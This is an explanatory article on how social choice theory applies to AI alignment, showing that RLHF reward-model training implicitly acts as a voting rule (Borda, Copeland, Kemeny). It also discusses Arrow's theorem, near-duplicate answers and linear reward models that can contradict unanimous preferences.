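# Social choice theory and AI alignment: how training methods combine conflicting human judgements

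## How models learn from human judgements, and what voting theory adds

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision. Economists, philosophers and political scientists developed it for elections and public policy. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend and want. Developers train language models using the judgements of many people, and those people disagree. Training combines their judgements mathematically, and the method used determines whose preferences prevail. A voting rule does the same in an election, and more than two centuries of work on voting provide precise terms for judging how well a rule does this.

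### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a base model, which has already learned to predict text and usually to imitate good example answers. Developers have the model write two answers to a prompt, and an annotator, a person who judges answers for use in training, picks the better one. They repeat this for many thousands of prompts and record each comparison as a prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one.

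These comparisons cover a tiny fraction of what a model could write, so the developers next train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, r. To connect scores with choices, they usually assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers answer x to answer y is a logistic function of the difference between the two answers' scores.

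P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Only gaps count, so adding five points to every score changes nothing. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the Bradley–Terry loss over all comparisons:

loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

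A comparison adds about 0.13 to this sum if the winner leads by two points and about 2.13 if it trails by two. Correcting scores that contradict the annotators therefore reduces the sum the most.

The last step changes the language model itself. Its policy, written π, is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible answer to a prompt. Developers adjust the policy to raise the average score of its answers, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

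(average of r(y) when π chooses y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_base)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y) / π_base(y)) over answers that the new policy gives. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. τ sets how strongly training keeps the new policy close to the base model, so a small τ lets the policy move far from it.

If training reaches the exact optimum, the resulting policy has a simple form, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, use to show how the learned scores change the probabilities of the model's answers. At the optimum, no small shift of probability from one answer to another can improve the total. That holds only if r(y) − τ log(π(y) / π_base(y)) is the same for every answer, and rearranging gives

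π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · exp(r(y) / τ)

Each answer keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) inverts this formula to use τ log(π(y) / π_base(y)) as the score, and fits the policy to the comparisons in one step with the same loss. It needs no separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

### Where disagreement enters

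Suppose a prompt has only two candidate answers, and 51 of 100 annotators prefer A while 49 prefer B. The loss is lowest when the Bradley–Terry formula returns exactly 51% for A, which happens when A's score exceeds B's by log(51/49), or about 0.04. If the base model gives A and B equally often, the trained model gives A 51% of the time with τ = 1, 60% with τ = 0.1, and 98% with τ = 0.01.

Two very different groups could have produced these comparisons, and training would give both the same scores and the same policy. In the first, all hundred people find the answers nearly equal and choose almost at random. In the second, 51 people firmly want A and 49 firmly want B. The Bradley–Terry assumption, as RLHF uses it, describes the first group: each answer has one true score, everybody perceives it imperfectly, and a minority vote is noise. A model that nearly always gives A does the first group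 no harm, but it leaves 49 people in the second with almost nothing they wanted.

Real annotators often resemble the divided group. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual labels behind two public datasets. In MultiPref, which has four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs, annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of pairs, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, which has three to five annotators per pair, they disagreed in 24%. The paper also sorts a sample of the disagreements by cause, with some cases having several causes. Length contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, unclear prompts to about a fifth in both, and errors in the answers to 14% and 24%. So most of the disagreement is real, but much of it concerns style, and the overall disagreement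 rates are a poor measure of moral conflict.

The same study trained reward models on these data. The models scored one answer above the other about as decisively when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's.

*Whose Gold?* (2026), a more recent count of MultiPref, found that the two expert annotators on a pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time, though this seems to include cases where only one of them saw a tie. With only two experts, these pairs have no majority label. Yet experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in the dataset identically, so disagreement over single answers can leave the overall ranking of models unchanged.

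*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about disagreement over values. It reports a survey of 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers to everyday prompts, some of which the researchers had picked to lean towards traditional or secular values, or towards security or self-expression. For example, a person who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" might get an answer that appeals to faith or one that does not. In every country, preferences centred on the balanced answers, but substantial numbers of people leaned in each direction. The researchers designed these choices to bring out differences, so the survey does not show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use. Ordinary comparison data probably understate them, because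 annotators can only disagree about answers they are shown. When models wrote four answers to a prompt in the usual way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average.

### Rules, profiles and axioms

Voting theory starts from a profile, a list of every voter's preferences over a set of alternatives. Here the voters are annotators and the alternatives are answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines a voting rule as a function that assigns a group decision to every possible profile. The decision may be one winner, several winners, or a ranking.

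Different voting rules can choose different winners from the same votes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three alternatives in which three well-known rules each choose a different winner. No outside fact settles which winner is right, so theorists compare rules by axioms, which are precisely stated requirements that a rule may meet or break. These axioms are less certain than the word suggests, because they are value judgements about what a fair procedure looks like, and people can reject them.

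Four axioms from voting theory recur throughout the alignment literature. Pareto optimality, or unanimity, is the least demanding. It requires a rule to rank x above y if every annotator prefers x to y.

A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats every other answer in a head-to-head majority vote. Many theorists hold that a voting rule should choose such an answer whenever one exists. Others think a large win in one comparison should be able to outweigh a narrow loss in another. The dispute goes back to the eighteenth century.

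Monotonicity means that more support never hurts an answer. If some annotators move x up in their rankings and change nothing else, x must not lose its place. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, violates this condition. Suppose 6 voters rank A, B, C; 5 rank C, A, B; 4 rank B, C, A; and 2 rank B, A, C. C is eliminated, its five votes pass to A, and A wins 11 to 6. Now suppose the last two voters move A to first place. B then has the fewest first places and is eliminated, its four remaining votes pass to C, and A loses 9 to 8.

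Two answers are clones if every annotator ranks them next to each other. Independence of clones requires that adding a clone of one answer should not change whether one of the other answers wins, or which one. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with a group choosing a restaurant, where 52% prefer the Chinese one and 48% the Indian one. If somebody lists the two floors of the Chinese restaurant as separate options, its supporters split 26 to 26, and the Indian restaurant wins under a rule that counts only first choices. Clones matter for language models because a model that writes several answers to one prompt will often write nearly the same answer twice.

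### Two examples

Two small profiles of a hundred annotators each will serve for the rest of the discussion.

In the two-group example, a user asks a contested question. Answer A is direct and takes a side, B is balanced, and C has the same content as B in clumsier words. From best to worst, 51 annotators rank the answers A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A. In the three-group example, the answers differ in substance. There, 40 annotators rank them A, B, C, 35 rank them B, C, A, and 25 rank them C, A, B.

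| Contest | Two-group example | Three-group example |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 51 to 49 | 65 to 35 |
| B against C | 100 to 0 | 75 to 25 |
| A against C | 51 to 49 | 40 to 60 |

In the two-group example, A is the Condorcet winner, beating both B and C by 51 votes to 49. Everyone prefers B to C, so any rule that respects unanimity must rank B above C. C is also a clone of B, because nobody ranks A between them, so including C should not affect whether A or B ranks higher.

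The three-group example has no Condorcet winner, because majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whichever answer the model gives, there is another answer that most annotators prefer.

No set of scores reproduces either column of the table. A cycle would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. In the two-group example, the contests of A against B and A against C both require a score gap of 0.04, so B and C would have equal scores, but everybody prefers B to C. A single-score reward model must therefore misrepresent some of the annotators' preferences, and the loss determines which ones. In this sense, RLHF contains a voting rule. As *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) recounts, researchers have found that the scores that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss rank answers in the same order as the Borda count.

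### Arrow's theorem

Early writers on voting looked for faults in one rule at a time. Kenneth Arrow, while a graduate student in economics, instead listed requirements and asked which rules meet all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states his result in its now standard form. A finite number of people each rank the same alternatives, with ties allowed, and the theorem applies five conditions to rules that derive a collective preference from those rankings.

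- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everybody strictly prefers x to y, the result puts x strictly above y.
- Nondictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the result follows in every profile.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective preference between x and y depends only on how people rank x against y, and not on where they place anything else.

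The theorem is that with more than two alternatives, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Majority voting on each pair meets every condition except social ordering, which it fails in the three-group example. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual practical lesson that, for rules that use only rankings, the way to avoid dictators and people with vetoes is to loosen independence, which leaves many rules to choose from.

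Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concluded that no unique voting rule exists for training a model while treating all annotators equally. Two developers with equally representative annotators may therefore build models that behave differently, so Mishra recommends that developers publish the rule they use, for instance in the model's documentation. This advice is sound even without Arrow's theorem, because reasonable rules disagree.

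Mishra's stronger claim, that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible, rests on a different theorem, by Amartya Sen. Sen proved that no rule can respect unanimity and also give at least two people the final say over a private matter each, such as the colour of their own walls, for every possible combination of people's preferences. This conflict arises when one collective choice has to cover everybody's private matters. Mishra's remedy is a family of models for particular groups and purposes, rather than one model that serves every preference.

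In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) warn against naively concluding from Arrow's theorem that direct public input is hopeless. They also point out that the desirable axioms depend on the decision being made. There are at least three ways around the theorem, each of which changes the aggregation rule's inputs or outputs.

Lotteries suit language models best because a model samples its answers, so it needs a probability distribution for each prompt, not necessarily a ranking. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) allowed probabilistic mixtures of alternatives as outcomes and kept Arrow's independence and Pareto conditions together with equal treatment of voters. For suitable kinds of preferences over mixtures, exactly one rule satisfies these conditions, whereas Arrow had found none. However, the collective preference need not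 be transitive. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) attributes the same independence property to maximal lotteries, the distributions that no other distribution beats in expected majority support.

A rule can also use more information than rankings. If people grade the alternatives, for example on a scale from excellent to terrible, then ordering them by median grade satisfies all five conditions, restated for grades, whenever the number of people is odd. This works only if people mean roughly the same thing by the same grade. Numerical utilities have the same difficulty. Sen showed that they don't avoid the impossibility result unless one person's gain can be compared with another's loss. A plain RLHF comparison records neither grades nor utilities. Some datasets collect a little more. For example, MultiPref annotators marked whether their preferred answer was slightly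 or significantly better.

Finally, some preference profiles may never occur. Suppose the answers to a prompt differ only in length, and each annotator has an ideal length and likes an answer less the further it is from that length in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked, and the economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting over them never cycles if the number of voters is odd. The winner is the median voter's favourite answer. Length is one of the most common sources of real disagreement, so cycles may well be rare on many prompts. But answers usually differ in several ways at once, and then Black's guarantee no longer holds.

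### How the field formed, and how training differs from an election

Baum described the problem before the chatbots appeared, in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which the journal accepted in 2017. Baum was replying to proposals that an AI should take its ethics from society as a whole, and objected that society has no single aggregate view to take. Someone must first decide whose views count (standing), how to find them out (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). Designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI, because any procedure for making them needs answers to the same questions. Baum was criticising social choice as an ethical foundation, and thought these decisions could matter more than whether to use social choice at all.

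How to combine conflicting human judgements became a practical question once RLHF was the main way of training chatbots. A workshop in Berkeley in December 2023 led to a position paper by Conitzer and colleagues, who proposed making the voting rule an explicit step in training. Dai and Fleisig worked on the same problem at about the same time and put more weight on distortion, a measure of how much benefit a voting rule can lose in the worst case. By 2026 there was enough theory for Halpern and colleagues to write a survey, in which they treat existing training methods as voting rules and examine the consequences.

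That survey identifies two features that distinguish alignment from an election. One is generalisation. In a textbook election, the candidates are fixed and every voter ranks them all. In alignment, an annotator sees only a few pairs from an unbounded supply of possible answers, and the reward model must then score unseen answers to new prompts for users who were never asked. The axioms therefore need restating. For example, Dai and Fleisig's version of unanimity covers unseen answers and unseen people: if everyone in the population would prefer one answer to another by more than some margin, the reward model must score the preferred answer higher by more than that margin.

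The other feature is that users interact with the policy, not the reward model, and a reward model that satisfies an axiom need not lead to a policy that does. With 51 annotators against 49, the reward model puts A ahead by 0.04 whatever the value of τ. But τ, which no annotator voted on, determines whether the minority sees its preferred answer about half the time or almost never.

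## The voting rule inside standard reward-model training

If the reward model can give each answer any score, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss ranks the answers to a prompt by the Borda count. Under this voting rule, an answer earns one point on each annotator's ballot for every answer ranked below it. Dividing an answer's total by the number of annotators times the number of other answers gives its Borda score, which is the share of annotators who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

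### From the loss to the Borda ranking

Take a single prompt with a fixed set of answers. Write P(x ≻ y) for the share of annotators who prefer x to y, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) for the logistic function. Suppose the data contain every pair equally often and reflect these shares exactly. Each pair then contributes to the loss in proportion to

−P(x ≻ y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(y ≻ x) · log σ(r(y) − r(x))

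Differentiating with respect to r(x) gives σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x ≻ y), which is the share that the model predicts for x minus the share that x really gets. The derivative of the whole loss is the sum of these differences over all the rivals of x. At the minimum this sum must be zero for every answer, so

Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ P(x ≻ y), with both sums over every y other than x

The right-hand side is x's Borda score multiplied by the number of its rivals. The fitted scores therefore reproduce each answer's average result exactly, even if they are wrong about individual contests.

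We still need to show that a higher Borda score means a higher reward. We add one half to both sides to include the comparison of x with itself, since σ(0) = 1/2. The left-hand side becomes f(r(x)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all answers z, including x. The function f is the same for every answer and rises strictly with t, because each of its terms does. So r(x) > r(y) exactly when x has a higher Borda score than y.

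Halpern and colleagues trace the equation between predicted and actual totals to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929 to rate tournament players. Several people rediscovered it, including Bradley and Terry, but all of them assumed the data followed a Bradley–Terry model. Anderson and colleagues stated the ranking result in nearly its present form in 2009, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated it for RLHF.

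Developers often add a penalty on large scores, (λ/2) Σ r(x)², which keeps the scores finite when, for example, everybody prefers one answer to all the others. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the penalty only adds a multiple of r(x) to the predicted total. That term also rises with the score, so the ranking stays the same.

The theorem also holds when some answers appear more often than others, if developers draw both answers in a pair independently from the same source. The Borda score is then the chance that a random annotator prefers x to a randomly drawn answer. If developers compare particular pairs more often than independent draws would, f is no longer the same function for every answer, and the last step of the proof fails.

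The least realistic condition is that each answer's score can be set independently of the others. A real reward model is one network that scores all answers with the same parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward model that is linear in fixed features of the answers cannot reproduce the Borda count and can even contradict a unanimous preference, which the Borda count never does. DPO minimises the same loss, so its fitted scores follow the Borda order under the same conditions and can depart from it when those conditions fail.

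### The two-group example

A earns 102 points, two from each of its 51 supporters. B earns 149, two from each of 49 annotators and one from each of the other 51. C earns 49. Their Borda scores are 0.51, 0.745 and 0.245. Solving the equations above with A's reward fixed at 0 gives B a reward of about 0.71 and C a reward of about −0.80. The table compares the annotators' preferences with those the fitted rewards predict.

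| Contest | Annotators | Fitted reward model |
|---|---|---|
| B preferred to A | 49% | 67% |
| A preferred to C | 51% | 69% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

The model's errors cancel out for each answer. For example, it overstates B's support against A by 18 percentage points and understates B's support against C by the same amount.

If the base model gives the three answers equally often, the trained model gives B about 58% of the time at τ = 1 and 97% at τ = 0.2. At τ = 0.2, A, the Condorcet winner, appears less than 3% of the time. The base model also matters, because the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one follows the Borda order. With the same rewards, a base model that gave A 80% of the time and the others 10% each would still give A 76% of the time after training at τ = 1, but only 19% at τ = 0.2.

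Without C, the only comparison is A against B, which A wins 51 to 49. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) stresses the difference between fitting one pair and fitting many. On a single pair, minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss always gives the majority's choice the higher score. The Borda ranking results from fitting one set of scores to several pairs at once.

If developers draw both answers in each comparison independently from the model's output, B overtakes A once C makes up more than 2% of that output. An answer that nobody ranks first can therefore change which of the other two the model favours.

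### Compromise or blandness

Whether this outcome is a fault depends on what a voting rule is for. If the model gives B, 49 annotators get their first choice and 51 their second. If it gives A, 51 get their first choice and 49 their last. Halpern and colleagues say Borda favours widely acceptable answers over those backed by a narrower majority, and ranks polarising answers low. That is a reasonable aim for a model that serves everybody with one policy.

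*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example where the Borda result is harder to defend. Two of five people rank three colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins with 7 points, ahead of blue with 6 and green with 2, although three of the five people put blue first. Critics of the Borda count have long complained that it favours bland alternatives that many people find tolerable over distinctive ones that some people strongly support and others strongly oppose.

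Borda uses positions in a ranking as a rough measure of how much people care. In the two-group example, 49 annotators place C between B and A, and Borda counts this as a sign that they mind A more than the other 51 mind B. This is partly reasonable, since the 49 prefer even a clumsily worded balanced answer to one that takes a side. But how heavily it counts depends on how often the model happened to write answers like C, which is unrelated to how much anyone cares.

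### Hidden context

The proof does not depend on why the comparisons conflict, and the disagreement need not be between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a comparison but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, the criterion they applied, a circumstance only they could see, and a passing error of judgement. In each case the data record only which answer won, and training averages over the missing information by Borda count.

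Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that this averaging does not account for how strong a preference is. Each hidden context has its own ranking of all the answers, and an answer's Borda score equals its average percentile across those rankings. An annotator's favourite answer therefore has the same percentile whether it is slightly or vastly better than the rest.

Their example is a chatbot that gives college admissions advice, mostly to users from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students, so training makes the model mention it less. Suppose the information reduces the benefit to 80% of users by one unit and increases it for the other 20% by ten units. Mentioning the grant then raises the average benefit by 1.2 units, but its Borda score against leaving it out is only 0.2.

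Ignoring the strength of preferences has advantages too. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a rule that fully counted intensity would favour the people with the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous. They also prove that Borda ranks answers by average utility when hidden context acts like random noise of the same kind on every answer. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) finds that RLHF comes close to the best possible model in average usefulness when the comparisons and the base model's answers have the same distribution.

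Siththaranjan and colleagues studied hidden context in real data using HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

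| Training data | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52% | 73% |
| Harmlessness only | 4% | 50% |
| Both | 25% | 68% |

The combined model was trained on comparisons made under both criteria, without information about which criterion applied to each, and it scored the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks. The experiment does not test whether the mixture follows Borda exactly, but it shows that the problem can arise even when every annotator follows instructions.

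Distributional preference learning, a proposed remedy, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters for that answer. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data. The drop revealed the conflict between the two criteria, even though the training data did not include which criterion applied.

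The researchers then ranked answers by the bottom 1% of their range of plausible scores. This cut the jailbreak figure from 25% to 20% in one version and 13% in the other, and agreement on helpfulness was about 66% in both. Judging an answer by its lowest plausible score is a cautious voting rule that gives a strong objection much more weight than Borda does.

### Majority-vote labels and Copeland's rule

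Developers can change the voting rule without changing the loss if they process the labels before training. Halpern and colleagues report that when several annotators judge the same pair, many developers keep only the majority's verdict. Every P(x ≻ y) is then 0 or 1, and the total on the right-hand side of the equation becomes the number of rivals that x beats. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that training on these labels ranks answers by Copeland's rule, which orders them by the number of majority contests they win. A Condorcet winner beats all its rivals, so it always comes first.

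In the two-group example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so majority-vote labels rank A first. They also discard the margins, so A's 51 to 49 lead over B looks the same as B's unanimous win over C, and the fitted rewards put A as far above B as B is above C. If the penalty on large scores limits both gaps to two points, a uniform base model trained at τ = 1 outputs A 87% of the time, although 49 annotators rank A last.

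The outcome differs in the three-group example, where each answer wins one contest, so all three get the same reward and training leaves the base policy unchanged. Borda puts B first.

Xiao and colleagues also use Copeland's rule to explain why RLHF works well despite Borda's faults. They assume that each pair has a single annotator, because a second label for every pair would double the cost of annotation. A pair's only label is automatically its majority, and they prove that RLHF then gives the highest reward to a Condorcet winner whenever the data contain one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) repeats the result under the same condition.

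The theorem is correct, but each of its majorities consists of one person. If a different random annotator labels each pair in the two-group example, A wins both its contests in 26% of the resulting datasets and B wins both in 49%. The other 25% contain a cycle, which gives all three answers the same reward. So B comes first almost twice as often as A, even though A would beat either of the other answers in a majority vote of all annotators.

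A reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once, so single labels on similar pairs can again add up to proportions, which would bring back something like Borda. Xiao and colleagues say that RLHF follows majorities largely by accident, because annotation budgets are tight, and they recommend majority-vote labels wherever developers collect several judgements per pair.

### Other loss functions

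Changing the loss function can also change the voting rule. But according to An and colleagues, two common alternatives to the logistic loss, the exponential and hinge losses, also behave much like Borda. All three penalise scores that contradict a comparison more heavily as the score gap grows, so the size of a majority matters as well as its direction.

A loss with an upper limit behaves differently. An and colleagues propose

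σ((r(loser) − r(winner)) / s)

where s is a small positive number. This is close to 1 if the model orders the pair wrongly and close to 0 if it orders the pair correctly. As s shrinks, the total approaches the number of comparisons that the model's ranking contradicts, and the ranking that minimises this number is the outcome of Kemeny's rule.

In the two-group example, the ranking A, B, C contradicts 98 of the 300 individual comparisons, compared with 100 for B, A, C and 102 for B, C, A. Kemeny's rule therefore narrowly puts A first. In the three-group example, A, B, C is again the best ranking, with 120 contradictions, and B, C, A comes next with 130. In this example, Borda chooses B, Kemeny's rule chooses A, and Copeland's rule produces a tie.

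An and colleagues also offer a Copeland-style loss, but their proofs support it less well. They show that it matches the majority preference when there are only two answers. With several answers, the loss still weights each pairwise contest by the size of the majority, and Copeland's rule does not use that size.

They tested both losses on artificial preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives, fitting a separate score to each alternative. When the data mixed several hidden groups, the logistic loss often failed to put a Condorcet winner first, while the Kemeny-style loss always succeeded. The experiments did not involve a language model. A bounded loss may be harder to train with, because its gradient is almost zero when the model is confidently wrong. An and colleagues prove results about the minimum of the loss, but do not establish whether training would reach it.

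### Near-duplicate answers

Adding even an exact copy of an answer can change a Borda ranking. In the three-group example, B leads with a score of 0.55, ahead of A with 0.525 and C with 0.425. Suppose the model writes A a second time and annotators split evenly between the two copies. Each copy of A then scores 0.517 and overtakes B, which falls to 0.483 because it loses to A by 35 to 65 and is now compared with it twice. Copying A also changes the result under Copeland's rule. The three answers tie before the copying, but afterwards C comes first with two wins because it beats both copies of A.

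Developers can find exact copies and merge their data. Near-duplicates, which may differ only by a synonym or a reordered sentence, are harder to deal with. For these cases Procaccia and colleagues define robustness to approximate clones. They represent each answer as a point in space, usually an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text. A training method is robust if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a new answer within ε of an existing one has two effects:

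- The new answer and its neighbour get rewards that differ by at most δ.
- No existing answer's reward changes by more than δ.

This requirement is stricter than the voting-theory version, which protects only the winner. It applies when the data reflect the annotators' true proportions, because extra comparisons in a small sample add real information. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard loss does not meet the requirement, even with exact copies.

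Their solution is to give crowded answers less weight. Each answer x gets a weight w(x), the fraction of the space of possible answers that lies closer to x than to any other answer in the data. The weights sum to 1, and the loss becomes

−Σ w(x) · w(y) · P(x ≻ y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) · r(x)²

The earlier proof still holds with these weights, so the rewards follow a weighted Borda score in which an answer with many near-duplicates counts for less as an opponent. In effect, the method estimates what the standard loss would be if the data covered the whole space of answers, using the results of the nearest neighbour for each missing answer. If the answers are spread evenly, the weights are equal and the method gives the same result as the standard loss.

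In the three-group example, suppose the two copies of A each get half the normal weight, or one sixth, while B and C get one third each. If each answer also counts as tied with itself, the weighted scores are 0.533 for B, 0.517 for A and 0.45 for C, so B leads again. The formula gives the same scores without the copy.

An answer and its near-duplicate do not always split their weight equally. Procaccia and colleagues give an example with three answers in a unit square, one of which has a weight of 0.375. When a near-duplicate of that answer is added, it gets a weight of 0.395 and the original's weight falls to 0.025, but the weights of the other two answers change by at most 0.035. The uneven split matters little because annotators judge the original and its near-duplicate almost alike.

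They also ran an experiment with a single prompt, "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The researchers trained reward models on two datasets, one with extra near-duplicates and one without. Under the standard loss, romance had the highest average reward without the extra near-duplicates, but art had the highest with them. Under the weighted loss, the average for each topic was roughly the same in both datasets.

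The experiment shows that near-duplicates can change which answers a neural reward model scores highly, even when each answer appears in only one comparison, a situation the theorem does not cover. It does not show how often this happens, because Procaccia and colleagues chose the example to expose the problem. They note that ordinary descriptions of Paris would probably divide less sharply into topics.

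The guarantee also depends on how distance is measured. Two answers that differ only by a "not" may be close together in an embedding, while two paraphrases are further apart. Developers must also define the space of possible answers. In the main experiment this was a cube with as many dimensions as the embedding, and most points in such a cube probably correspond to no sensible text. An eccentric answer far from all the others can therefore get a large weight. Halpern and colleagues conclude that developers who use the method no longer have to find duplicates, but must instead specify when two answers are close.

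The theorem also assumes that annotators value close answers almost equally. B and C in the two-group example break this assumption if the embedding places them close together, which it may well do because they have the same content. They are clones in the voting-theory sense, yet everybody prefers B to C. Suppose the method gives A a weight of one half and B and C one quarter each. B still leads with a weighted score of 0.62, against 0.505 for A, because its wins over C count towards its score. A would come first only if C's weight fell below 2%.

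## When a reward model contradicts a unanimous preference

Training is guaranteed to follow the Borda count, and so to respect unanimity, only if each answer's score can change independently. In a real reward model the scores share parameters, so raising one also changes others. The shared parameters let the model score answers that nobody has compared, but they can also make it reverse a preference that every annotator holds.

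### Answers as points, preferences as directions

Luise Ge and colleagues, in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest model of this kind and call the setting linear social choice. Each answer is a point x in a space with d dimensions, one for each feature. The reward model is a list of d weights, θ, and an answer's score is the weighted sum of its features:

r(x) = θ · x = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d

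Each annotator also has a list of weights, v, and prefers the answer that scores higher under it. An annotator therefore prefers x to y exactly when v · (x − y) is positive, so for a given v the preference depends only on the difference between the two points. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also relies on this property. Both θ and v can be drawn as arrows, and an answer scores higher the further it lies in the arrow's direction.

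In the linear case, developers use a language model's embedding as the reward model's features, keep the embedding fixed and train only a final linear layer. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often train the embedding too, so the linear case is a simplification.

A linear model cannot produce every ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three answers at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. A positive weight ranks them 2, 1, 0 and a negative weight ranks them 0, 1, 2, so the model cannot produce the other four possible rankings. A model with d features can give each answer any score, and so produce any ranking, if there are at most d + 1 answers and their points are in general position, but real reward models score far more answers than they have features.

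Ge and colleagues prove that under this restriction the usual training losses can violate Pareto optimality. Their theorem covers any loss on the gap r(loser) − r(winner) that meets two conditions:

- Some gap gives a lower loss than a tie does.
- The loss is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex.

The logistic, exponential and hinge losses all qualify. For each such loss, there is a set of answers and annotators for which everyone prefers x to y but the best-fitting linear reward model scores y higher. This happens even though the data contain every annotator's full ranking, so collecting more labels on the same answers would not help.

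### Why fitting gives up a unanimous comparison

Hollender and Kraiczy, in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, isolate the cause in an example with one annotator, three answers and a θ whose length must be one. In a version with specific numbers, X is at (1, 0), Y at (0, 0) and Z at (−0.01, 0.01). The annotator's weights are (0.5, 1), which give X a score of 0.5, Z 0.005 and Y 0, so the annotator ranks them X, Z, Y.

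The obvious choice for θ is the annotator's own direction, but the Bradley–Terry loss is lower in a different one.

| Comparison | Distance between answers | Loss in the annotator's direction | Loss in direction (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 1.00 | 0.494 | 0.313 |
| X over Z | 1.01 | 0.496 | 0.311 |
| Z over Y | 0.014 | 0.691 | 0.698 |
| Total | | 1.681 | 1.322 |

Turning θ to (1, 0) lowers the loss on the two long comparisons by 0.37 and raises it on the short one by only 0.007. The best direction is within half a degree of (1, 0), and it ranks the answers X, Y, Z, which reverses a preference of the only person the model learned from.

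If θ could be any length, the problem would not arise, because scaling up the annotator's own weights would bring all three losses as close to zero as desired. Hollender and Kraiczy describe the fixed length as a budget. Comparisons between distant answers, or in directions that occur often, have the most influence on how it is allocated during training.

Ordinary training imposes no such limit, but disagreement between annotators has a similar effect. If some people prefer x to y and others prefer y to x, the loss penalizes a large score gap in either direction, which keeps θ short.

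Ge and colleagues use this effect in their proof. Suppose two thirds of annotators have weights (1, 1) and one third have weights (−1, 0). Answers D, E and F are at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the two groups rank them in opposite orders. The Bradley–Terry fit gives rewards of about 0.94 for D, 0.47 for E and 0 for F, so the fitted weights θ are about (0.47, 0).

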